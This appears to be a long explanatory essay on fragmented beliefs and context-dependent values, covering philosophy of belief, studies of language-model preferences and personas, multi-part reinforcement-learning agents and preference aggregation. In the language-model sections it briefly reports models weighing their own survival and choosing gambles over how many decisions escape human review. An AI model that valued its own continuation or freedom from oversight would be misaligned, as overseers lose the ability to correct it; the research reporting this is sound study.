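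Lewis acts sensibly on one consistent map when he is on the street and on another when he is on the train. The street and the railroad are parallel on both maps, but they run east–west on one and north–south on the other. Egan objects to describing him as having a single set of beliefs that contains a contradiction, since he doesn't behave like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible layout. Lewis wrote that his body of beliefs "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." Philosophers call beliefs like these *fragmented*.

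A list of someone's maps is not enough to predict what he will do, because another person might have the same two maps but swap the situations in which he uses them. A person's location may not determine which map he uses either. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which Ron plays excellent chess while giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. His beliefs about strategy seem to differ between playing and advising, though he does both at the same time in the same room.

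Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she lives in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Similarly, a telephone directory is a quick way to find a person's number but almost useless for finding out whose number you have. Elga and Rayo represent this with an *access table*, which lists kinds of choice and the information available to the agent in each. In Jack's table, the row for answering the first question includes the fact that Beatrice lives in 23-H, but the row for answering the second doesn't.

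*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) makes the table part of a decision theory. It begins with the example of John Watson, who must solve a hard logic problem within seconds or a bomb will explode. The answer is on a note beside him. Looking at the note is clearly reasonable, but standard theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer, with nothing to gain from looking.

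Requiring him only to accept obvious consequences doesn't help. Suppose that A₁ obviously implies A₂, which obviously implies A₃, and so on to Aₙ, the answer. If his confidence *q* may never fall at an obvious step, then *q*(A₁) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ), so he must be at least as confident of the answer as of the starting point. Elga and Rayo avoid this by giving him several probability functions, each coherent, and letting obvious information become available in batches as his attention shifts. Their rule is that an agent facing a choice of kind *c* should maximize expected utility using *P*꜀, the probability function in the table's row for *c*. If the table has only one row, this is the ordinary rule.

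A ticket pays $10 if some English word ends in the letters MT. A woman who can't think of one puts the chance at 10%, so she values the ticket at $1 and sells it for $4. Then someone mentions the word "dreamt". She now thinks the ticket is almost certain to pay and buys it back for $7. Both trades follow the rule, but she has lost $3, much as the official lost money on the ambulance.

Fragmentation may still be useful. Elga and Rayo cite Christopher Cherniak's argument that no creature with a mind like ours could search its whole memory before each decision, so it needs a small store of information that it can check quickly. On their theory, ordinary agents should often spend time unifying their beliefs, but rationality does not require them to do so completely. Limited access to information may also have other explanations. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes the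 view that people have several belief states from an alternative about how they process representations.

### What changes with the context

These accounts allow different things to vary. The table below also includes Dietrich and List's account of motives, described earlier.

| Account | What depends on context | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dietrich and List | Which properties of an option matter | The ranking of bundles of properties |
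| Shard theory | Which learned influences are active, and how strongly | The world model that they share |
| Elga and Rayo | Which information is available | The utility function |

In a footnote, Elga and Rayo suggest that a fuller theory could put a value function in each row beside the probability function. This would cover the official, whose values differ between offices, as well as Jack, whose available information differs between questions. The table would still give the agent one row for each choice, so the official would use either her roads ceiling or her clinic ceiling. In shard theory, several shards can be active at once, so if a roads meeting reminded her of patients, she might settle on a ceiling between the two.

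It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether beliefs or values have changed. Suppose the official uses the clinic formula, 8*L* − *M*, in both jobs, but at the roads office she expects schemes to save only a quarter of the lives that engineers promise. She will then pay at most $2 million per promised life on the roads and $8 million in the clinic, as before. She might even have read an audit showing that road schemes save every life the engineers promise, and be able to quote it at the clinic, but never think of it at the roads office.

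We could show her the audit at the roads office. If she then raises her ceiling to $8 million, the difference came from the information she was using. If she accepts the audit and stays at $2 million, she probably values the lives differently. The two cases also call for different remedies. The woman with the ticket made a mistake when she sold it, because "dreamt" was an English word all along, so she has a reason to prefer her later judgment. The official has no similar fact to help her choose between her roads ceiling, her clinic ceiling and something in between.

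Both kinds of account become uninformative if we can divide contexts as finely as we like. Egan warns that if we may give a person a new map for every action, we can explain anything he does and will learn nothing about him. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to capture most of what an agent does sensibly, but coarse enough to give a systematic description. Shard theory needs a similar limit, and its appeal to past rewards could supply one if researchers could check an agent's history. They can check the maze network's history because they know where the cheese was in every training maze, but they usually have to guess at a person's.

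## What language models prefer in different contexts

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Researchers can ask it to make the same choice thousands of times and change only the context. Each question can start a new conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones the way they did for the students who priced noises.

### From choices to utilities

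Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences by forced choice, in which the model reads two outcomes, such as receiving $10,000 and saving 100 elephants, and has to pick one. They repeat each pair many times, and they swap the order of the options because some models favour whichever comes first.

A *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, turns these choices into utilities. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly from one occasion to the next, with an average of μ and a spread of σ, and that the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance of choosing A over B is then

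P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the square root is 1 for every pair. If a language model chooses A over B 84% of the time, A's average utility is 1 higher than B's. If it chooses B over C 69% of the time, B's is 0.5 higher than C's. A should then be 1.5 above C, so the language model should choose A over C about 93% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, these utilities don't fit.

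Fifty outcomes form 1,225 pairs, so a good fit means that two numbers per outcome can reproduce 1,225 frequencies. That would be impossible if many strong preferences formed cycles. But these utilities measure how reliably the language model picks one outcome over another, whereas the traveller's utilities came from lotteries. The method also treats whatever doesn't fit as noise. If a language model chooses A over B 90% of the time in one context and 10% of the time in another, someone who pools the answers will conclude that it is indifferent. A good fit in one context is therefore evidence only of coherence within that context.

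*Utility Engineering* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, February 2025) applied this method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes. It argued that coherent values emerge as models get larger, and that models from different developers converge on similar values. It also treated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model values as much as one life in another, as stable properties of the model. The fitted utilities remained stable under translation into seven languages, rephrasing and added unrelated text. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these changes gave the model a different task.

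### Five writing contexts

Trhlik and colleagues asked five language models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no writing task. Each question followed a line that set the context and preceded an instruction to reason within that context. The model could write a short passage before choosing. The 50 outcomes involved human lives, money, animals, world events, resources for AI systems and the model's own survival. The researchers collected 122,500 choices from each model and fitted separate utilities for each context.

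The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But an average of 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The exchange rate between two outcomes, which is the ratio of their utilities, also varied between contexts. For the median pair, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest.

Many outcomes can change rank even when the correlation is this high. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 corresponds to outcomes typically moving about four places, and the average move here was 2.5. Nuclear war stays near the bottom and saving lives stays well above owing money, while outcomes with similar ranks trade places. The 60.8% figure is high partly because each outcome had ten pairs of contexts in which to change. On average, 21.9% of outcomes changed significantly within a single pair.

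Exchange rates between outcomes can change even when their ranking doesn't. Suppose one outcome has a utility of 6 in both a news article and a Reddit post, while another has a utility of 2 in the article and 4 in the post. The first outcome is worth three of the second in the article but only one and a half in the post. The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, while the average gap between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. For the most variable 5% of pairs, the rate changed by a factor of 38 or more, probably because some outcomes have utilities close to zero, where a small change has a large effect on a ratio.

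These ratios depend on where zero is, so the researchers gave "no change" a utility of 0 in every context. By the rule for joining local utility functions, that outcome and one other fix the scale, and all the remaining utilities must then match across contexts. They don't, so if we take the fitted utilities at face value, these models lack global coherence over the 50 outcomes. They are less inconsistent than the official, though, whose price for a life is four times as high in the clinic as on the roads. The rate at which these models traded money for lives varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

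Rankings were least stable within the groups for human lives, animals and the model's own survival, and most stable for world events, which include extremes like nuclear war. In the school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

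Random noise doesn't explain such shifts. In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. Llama 3.3 70B's answers differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two contexts. Rewording the question produced a significant difference in 10% of tests, and changing the amount of randomness in the model's output did so in 5%, which is about what chance would produce. All five models also shifted in the same direction, ranking countries of the Global South higher in the video script and lower when there was no writing task. The bare question that earlier studies used is therefore one more context, and its results are no closer to a model's "real" values than those from other contexts.

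It is less clear whether larger models are more consistent across contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest share of significant rank changes, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, had the lowest. But this share partly reflects how steady a model's choices are, because steadier choices make small changes easier to detect. Outcomes moved by an average of 2.7 places for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, yet more of the larger model's changes were significant. Exchange rates give a clearer comparison. For the median pair, the highest rate was 1.69 times the lowest for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.15 times for Llama 3.3 70B and 3.68 times for Claude. This suggests that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models may not extend across contexts, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

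Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guesses about what the user expects. A ghostwriter may take one side in a newspaper column and the other in a forum post without changing her mind, because she is trying to write what the client wants. A language model that predicts what a typical Reddit user would say could produce the same pattern. The researchers reply that the model's choices depend on context either way. That is enough for someone who wants to predict the choices, but it doesn't settle whether the model has one goal. If the model always aims to meet the user's expectations, its goal stays the same across contexts and only the expectations change. Researchers could test this by telling the model exactly what the user expects in every context and checking whether the exchange rates still change.

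### One direction, several personas

A language model can also adopt a *persona*, a character with its own preferences. Most chatbots play a helpful assistant by default, but a paragraph of instructions can make one answer as a villain, or as a mathematician who hates writing prose. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated whether different personas share any internal mechanisms.

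Researchers gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks, asked it to choose which to do, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's activity, to predict these utilities. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the probe predicts a higher utility for activity further along it. On tasks not used in training, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the assistant's utilities.

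The researchers then applied the same probe to the network's activity while it played other characters. The hardest case was an evil persona whose utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, whereas a probe that only detected what the assistant likes should have had a slightly negative one. The +0.24 correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. But the probe also predicted the preferences of every other persona they tested better than the assistant's utilities did.

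The direction affects choices as well as predicting them. Gilg and colleagues added it to the network's activity over the description of one task and subtracted it over the description of the other. Going from the strongest push against a task to the strongest push for it raised the model's chance of choosing that task from about 5% to about 95%, on average across six personas. The researchers could also use the direction to make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which its instructions oppose. This suggests that the direction does more than make the model follow its persona's instructions more closely.

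The evidence comes mainly from one model and from personas described in a prompt. The same kind of steering did not work on Qwen 3.5 122B, a larger model. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into that model, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the assistant. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to fit several characters' preferences into the same space, while a larger one can keep them separate.

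Even a fully shared mechanism would not imply a shared goal. Suppose the official puts the same green stamp on every scheme she likes, in both offices. An observer could use the stamp to predict what she will approve, and a thief could use it to get any scheme approved, but her ceilings in the two offices would still differ. Similarly, the direction in Gemma seems to register how good a task is according to whichever character is active. The assistant and the evil persona share some of the same mechanism but have different preferences, and each would often undo the other's work.

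Some people suspect that a single underlying agent, with preferences of its own, is behind all of a model's personas. If so, probes trained on several personas might have picked up preferences common to them all. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such preferences, but a linear probe could miss them. A shared scale might still help a network weigh considerations from different contexts against each other, but the experiments didn't test this.

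### Stable orders and unstable amounts

Language models can give inconsistent amounts when asked about the same preference in two ways. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In some questions, they asked for the most the person would pay for one item. In others, they presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

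For example, a model might say that someone would pay up to $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B. If A costs $300 and B costs $350, B is the better deal by $50. But when the model compares the two offers directly, it might say that B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A. That answer favours A, so no single dollar value for each flight fits both answers.

Ford and colleagues looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted each model's answers, much as Jiang and colleagues' method looks for the best-fitting scores, and measured the remaining error. No model's answers fitted a single set of values in all the cases tested. Depending on the model, the error averaged between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, so most choices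 would have been the same with either kind, even though the amounts often differed.

These questions were about a described person's preferences, so a model could have settled preferences of its own and still estimate someone else's badly. The study had no human comparison group, and people are inconsistent in similar ways. Still, the results suggest that giving a model a single description of one person's tastes doesn't guarantee that its answers will fit a precise utility function, even within that context.

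In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found a similar pattern when twelve models chose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive and respected dominance. But moving an investment to another position in the list, or adding a third that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change the strength of a model's preference.

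A language model assigns a score to each possible next piece of text, and the gap between two scores determines how often it gives one answer instead of the other. At a standard setting, it chooses A over B about 95% of the time when the gap is 3 in favour of A, and about 73% of the time when the gap is 1. If a change in the options offered shrinks the gap from 3 to 1, the model chooses A less often but still prefers it. Buchanan and Foster note that such shifts would change the ordering only when a model was already close to indifferent. Anchors had a similar effect on Ariely and colleagues' students, changing the prices they gave more than their rankings.

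### Beliefs and attitudes to risk

In other tests, more capable models were more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied beliefs about whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in a game of deception is the secret "werewolf", and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each case, they asked for 16 answers, including probabilities, bets and decisions such as whether to test the patient. They then estimated one degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, this estimate explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the remaining answers. It was a much worse predictor for weaker models.

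Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in several ways. They might tell the model to act if the probability is above one third, tell it to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Someone who maximizes expected points should act at the same probability each time. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the decision was a bet, but this framing effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

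This is better evidence of one set of beliefs than of one set of values. Whether a patient has kidney disease has a right answer that training can push a model towards, and in the decisions that tested framing, the prompt specified how the model should act or how bad each error would be. Trhlik and colleagues, by contrast, did not tell their models how many dollars a life was worth. A model's beliefs about a case also changed with its reasoning. In two models that Smolin and Wilder tested, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case depended on which line of reasoning it happened to produce first.

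Newer models also tend to have a more uniform attitude to risk across contexts. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.6 treated it as worth about 9.5. The gamble's average payout is 10 tokens, but the researchers count 9.5 as risk neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens. They then put similar gambles into stories about farming, medicine, investment and the model's own freedom to act, and compared the answers with those for the same gambles without a story. In older versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, between 5 and 13 situations changed the model's attitude to risk, compared with at most one in the newer versions.

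The older models usually calculated the expected payoff correctly, but they chose against it because of the story more often than newer models did. Among choices that followed the expected payoff, the share of written answers that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These answers may not reflect how a model actually decides, but they are consistent with the change in behaviour.

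Greater capability doesn't always have this effect. Claude Opus 5, also a recent model, was more cautious in nine of thirteen stories than the bare numbers predicted, especially when its own autonomy or influence was at stake. It was also more cautious with tokens for a person than with its own. That difference needn't be inconsistent if tokens for a person and tokens for a machine are different outcomes.

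Mikaelson and colleagues also found that models were more stable when a story made clear which rule applied, such as never letting a bridge fall below the safety level at which it must close. Changes in wording had more effect when the story left unclear whether to maximize a quantity or hold back. This may help explain why models look coherent when they judge bets but less so when they rank lives, animals and their own survival, where the question doesn't indicate which rule to use.

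An agent can also have the same attitude to risk in every context and still have several goals. The official is risk neutral in both jobs, so she would pass this test despite her two exchange rates. In one of the stories, an AI system could either have 34 of every 100 decisions free from human review or take an even chance of 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the gamble because it averages 45. If it applies the same rule to a farm's harvest or a city's bus trips, it is risk neutral in every context, but the rule doesn't determine how much harvest it would give up for one more unreviewed decision.

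## Several local value functions steering one agent

The official uses one ranking at a time because she is only ever in one office. In shard theory, several learned influences can be active at once and jointly determine what the person does. Whether the resulting behavior looks like that of a single maximizer depends on how each part calculates an action's value and how the agent combines these values. Computer scientists have studied this in programs built from parts with separate goals, and economists have studied a similar problem in groups that must make a joint decision.

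### Adding up the parts' values

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of simpler parts, each with its own rewards. Each part learns by trial and error how much of its own reward to expect, immediately and later, from each action. This estimate is the part's *Q-value* for the action. A central arbitrator adds the parts' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

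Suppose the agent has two parts and four options. One move gives a reward of 1 to the first part only, another gives 1 to the second part only, and a compromise gives 0.6 to each. Each of these three moves ends the task. The agent can also wait, which gives no reward but leaves the same options for the next step. The compromise has the highest total reward, at 1.2, but neither part would recommend it if each recommended only its favourite action. Q-values avoid this problem because they give the arbitrator a number for every action.

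However, the outcome depends on what each part assumes about the future. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as an immediate one, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each part calculates as if it will control the next move. Each then values waiting at 0.9, because it could take its favourite move one step later. Waiting scores 1.8 in total and the compromise only 1.2, so the agent waits. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the agent never moves. This happens for any γ above 0.6.

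Each part correctly calculates what waiting would be worth if that part took over, but they can't both take over, so the sum of the two values is too high. Russell and Zimdars report that the agent behaves poorly overall when its parts use Q-learning, in which each part assumes it will take over. With Sarsa, each part learns from what the agent actually does next, and the agent arrives at the best policy for the total reward. In the example, the parts lower their estimates for waiting after each unrewarded step, until the compromise has the higher total. After that, waiting is worth 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54 to each part, or 1.08 in total, so the agent sticks with the compromise.

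*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a general condition for getting stuck. If the agent can achieve only one of two goals, worth *r*₁ and *r*₂, it waits for ever when γ is greater than both *r*₁/(*r*₁ + *r*₂) and *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂). Waiting then scores higher than either goal, so adding some randomness would not help. This differs from the similar case of Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't break the tie between food and water.

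An agent can get stuck even when its goals are compatible. For example, an agent might have fruit two steps to its north, east and west, and a wall to its south. It could collect all three pieces in turn, but each step towards one takes it further from the other two. If the discount factor γ is between 0.5 and 1, walking into the wall has the highest total value across the three pieces, so the agent stays where it is.

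Laroche and colleagues saw this in a small game modelled on Pac-Man, where the agent gained 1 for each fruit and lost 10 when a ghost touched it. The agent had a separate part for each place where fruit might appear. When γ was 0.9 and each part calculated as if it were in control, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 led to nearly perfect play, because the agent went for whatever fruit was nearby. The agent also played nearly perfectly with γ at 0.9 when each part evaluated the agent's actual behaviour. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, this agent did much better than the one with short-sighted parts, because the noise made distant fruit hard for those parts to detect. So a short horizon can hide a lack of coordination between parts, but it also makes the agent ignore distant rewards.

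Laroche and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the best policy for the total reward if every part evaluates the agent's actual behaviour and has all the relevant facts. When all parts assume the same next action, their values add up to the value of the total reward, so the arbitrator acts as a single maximizer of the total would when it chooses the highest sum. If each part has only some of the facts, it can only estimate what the agent will do, and the proof no longer applies. The parts in the game still learned to play well, although each used only the agent's position and whether its own fruit remained.

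Nothing in this agent needs to represent the total reward as a goal, since the arbitrator only adds numbers. Yet the agent trades one part's reward against the other's at the same rate in every situation, and that rate comes from the designer. If she multiplied all of the first part's rewards by ten, that part would rank its options as before, but the agent would take that part's favourite move, which would then score 10 against 6.6 for the compromise. Utility has no natural unit, so something other than the parts' preferences has to set their weights.

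### Parts that differ in patience

Adding up values can also fail when the parts discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The sums for four plans are:

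| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Neither part would put anything off if it alone controlled the agent, since one would always play and the other would always work.

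Pitis proves that this problem extends beyond simple addition. Under some technical conditions, no method of combining the preferences of parts with different discount factors can produce preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, are indifferent whenever every part is, and don't change merely because time passes.

The agent can stop putting off work if its weights depend on how much time has passed. Measured from the first day, a day's delay multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. On the second day, the agent should keep those multipliers instead of resetting both to 1. It then starts work, because starting scores 0.9 · 3 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68. This needs only one extra number for each part. But the weight on play keeps shrinking relative to the weight on work, so the more patient part gradually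 comes to determine what the agent does.

### Perfect subtasks and a poor whole

Parts can also control the agent one after another. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* studies programs that divide a long task into subtasks and learn a policy for each. The overall policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most reward possible under that division. It is *recursively optimal* if it performs each subtask as well as possible by that subtask's own standard, given how it performs any smaller subtasks within that subtask.

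Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to get from one room to a goal in the next in as few moves as possible. The wall between the rooms has two doors, and the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The robot's subtasks are to leave the first room and then to reach the goal. If it starts 5 moves from the upper door and 3 from the lower one, it leaves by the lower door and needs 9 moves in total, although the route through the upper door takes only 7. The robot still does each subtask in the fewest possible moves, given that it starts the second one at the lower door.

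Unlike the official, the robot uses the same exchange rate everywhere, since each move is worth −1 in both rooms. It takes the longer route because its first subtask gives both doors the same value. If we assign the upper door a value of −2 and the lower door a value of −6, the robot compares −5 − 2 = −7 with −3 − 6 = −9 and takes the shorter route through the upper door.

These values summarize everything that happens after the robot leaves the room. If someone moves the goal, the values of the doors change even though the first room stays the same. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, describe this as a dilemma. Ignoring such values risks poor behaviour, but storing them can take a lot of memory because they depend on all later rewards. Their solution, which works in many cases, builds a subtask's exit values from Q-values at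 higher levels of the hierarchy.

Dietterich settles for recursive optimality because it lets a program learn a subtask once and reuse it without considering what comes next. In his experiments, when the subtasks could also ignore irrelevant facts, this was much faster than learning the whole task at once. But small mistakes in defining a subtask can be serious. For example, if the robot can go back through the doors, and leaving the second room counts as finishing the second subtask, it may walk back and forth between the rooms forever.

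The problem doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one way. If the first room had a single door, the quickest way out would always be part of the quickest route to the goal. Separate local standards are therefore safest where one context has little effect on where the next one starts.

### Parties with the same beliefs

So far, a designer has chosen the weights. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi investigated what form a group's ranking must take when its members have different utility functions. He assumed that the members and the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

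*V* = *c* + *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ.

An example with a group of two shows why. Outcome A gives the members utilities of 10 and 0, B gives them 0 and 10, and C gives them 5 and 5. Both members are indifferent between C and an even chance of A or B, so the group must be indifferent too. Its utility for C is therefore halfway between its utilities for A and B. The same reasoning applies to all mixtures, and only a weighted sum of the members' utilities satisfies every case. A group that preferred C because it is more equal would have to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

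Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later economists proved the result in several other ways. Pitis emphasizes that the weights are the same in every situation. They need not be positive if the group is only required to be indifferent when all its members are, so the group could count a sociopath's wishes against an option. We can rule this out by also requiring the group to prefer whatever all its members prefer.

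We can apply Harsanyi's theorem to the official by treating her two rankings as those of two members of a group. With positive weights *a* and *b*, the sum is *a*(2*L* − *M*) + *b*(8*L* − *M*), which implies one ceiling of (2*a* + 8*b*)/(*a* + *b*) million dollars per life, always between $2 million and $8 million. The theorem therefore gives her a single ceiling if she accepts its assumptions, but doesn't determine which one.

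### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017) drop this assumption in *Servant of Many Masters*. They consider a machine that acts for two *principals*, which could be people, companies or states. They look for *Pareto-optimal* policies, where no change would make one principal better off without making the other worse off.

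In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects a utility of 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

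A robot that always gave Alice's utility the same weight could not act this way. If her weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore gives Alice everything if *r* is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if it is below 1/3, and otherwise splits the cake, whatever the colour. Even if the robot uses the colour to break ties at *r* = 1/3 or 2/3, either Alice or Bob expects no more than 20.

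Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal robot must multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the robot has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave it 0.1. After the robot sees a red cake, Alice has 90% of the total weight and gets the cake. Small disagreements can add up. If one principal gives a probability of 0.6 to each of ten independent events that occur, and the other gives 0.4, the first ends up with about 58 times as much weight as the second.

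The robot still maximizes a fixed sum in one sense, because before it sees anything, its policy gives the highest average of Alice's expected utility, calculated from her beliefs, and Bob's, calculated from his. Critch and Russell also show that the policy is optimal for a single imaginary decision problem in which a hidden coin toss determines at the start whether Alice is right about the world and only her utility counts, or Bob is right and only his counts. A red cake is evidence that the coin favoured Alice, so an ordinary expected utility maximizer would give it to her. An observer can therefore fit one utility function to the robot, but only by including the result of the imaginary coin toss in the outcomes, which is much like including the context in them.

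It isn't obvious that Alice and Bob should want this robot. Their beliefs can't both be right, and if red and green are in fact equally likely, the bet gives each of them 15 on average instead of 20. Economists call this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because people support the same policy for contradictory reasons. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves a related impossibility result for a society that must follow unanimous preferences and may rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one member does. Such a society can respect everyone's preferences only if its members share a single set of probabilities. Pitis suggests that an agent could justifiably apply its own probabilities to everyone's utilities, which would bring back fixed weights. But by their own beliefs, Alice and Bob would each expect less from a robot that did this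 than from the one that bets.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which gives an earlier version of the result, Critch stresses that the principals must know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The parts of one mind seem less likely to do this, since they might pool their evidence. In shard theory, the parts share a world model, so Harsanyi's assumption of common beliefs fits them better. The fragmented beliefs that Elga and Rayo describe differ, often because a person can't bring the relevant information to mind, so Critch's assumption doesn't fit them well either. Neither theorem shows that an agent's parts would agree on a Pareto-optimal policy.

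### When changing weights still serve one plan

An agent with several value functions acts as one maximizer if its parts share probabilities and a discount factor, count towards the total with fixed weights, and evaluate actions by what the whole agent will do next, including after each part's own task is over. An agent can break some of these conditions and still follow a single plan. For example, the patient worker and the cake robot both change their weights, but by a rule that was part of the plan from the start.

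We can test whether a change in weights belongs to such a plan by asking whether the agent would give something up in advance to prevent it. Alice and Bob would give up nothing to stop their robot from favouring whoever was right about the cake, because they wanted it to do that. The official, however, might give something up for a rule against buying ambulances at the clinic, and the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle makes an effort to keep her own weights from changing. The shopper can have the same beliefs about sweets, health and money throughout the shop and still have no single plan that she would accept in every aisle.

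## Whether a long plan needs a stable objective

A plan may have to span several contexts, and an agent may rank outcomes differently in each. The plan can still succeed if the values the agent uses at each step agree with those it uses at the next.

### Values that agree from step to step

Suppose the official has a grant to spend over a year. In January, at city hall, she chooses whether to build a bridge or a depot for emergency vehicles. If she builds the depot, she decides in June, at the roads office, whether to fill it with ambulances or snowploughs. In December, at the clinic, she decides who will crew the ambulances or which streets the snowploughs will clear.

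| Plan | Lives saved | Hours of traffic delay prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9 | 20,000 |
| Depot, ambulances, paramedics | 12 | 25,000 |
| Depot, ambulances, volunteers | 7 | 25,000 |
| Depot, snowploughs, hospital streets | 4 | 30,000 |
| Depot, snowploughs, motorways | 2 | 45,000 |

For now, assume that she cares only about lives, wherever she is. We can find her best plan by working backwards. In December she would choose paramedics over volunteers, so a depot full of ambulances is worth 12. A depot full of snowploughs is worth 4, so an empty depot is worth 12, the higher of the two. The bridge is worth 9. If she chooses the option with the highest value at every step, she builds the depot, buys ambulances and hires paramedics, which is the best plan in the table.

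In general, let *V*ₜ(*s*) be the value of being in state *s* at step *t*. If only the final state matters, the values should satisfy

*V*ₜ(*s*) = max *V*ₜ₊₁(*s′*),

where the maximum is over every state *s′* that the agent can reach from *s* in one step. At the last step, *V*(*s*) is just the utility of *s*. This is a simple form of the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, a position is worth as much as the best position one move away. An agent that always makes the best next move then keeps the same value from start to finish, as the official keeps her 12, so it ends with the best outcome it could have reached.

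*Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99, and only the final number scores. Each turn offers four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. There are over a million sequences of operations, but only 1,000 combinations of a number and a turn. A program can store a value for each combination in a *cache* and check it against the values of the few combinations that can come next. From 23, for example, the operations lead to 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the value stored for 23 on one turn must equal the highest value stored for those four numbers on the next.

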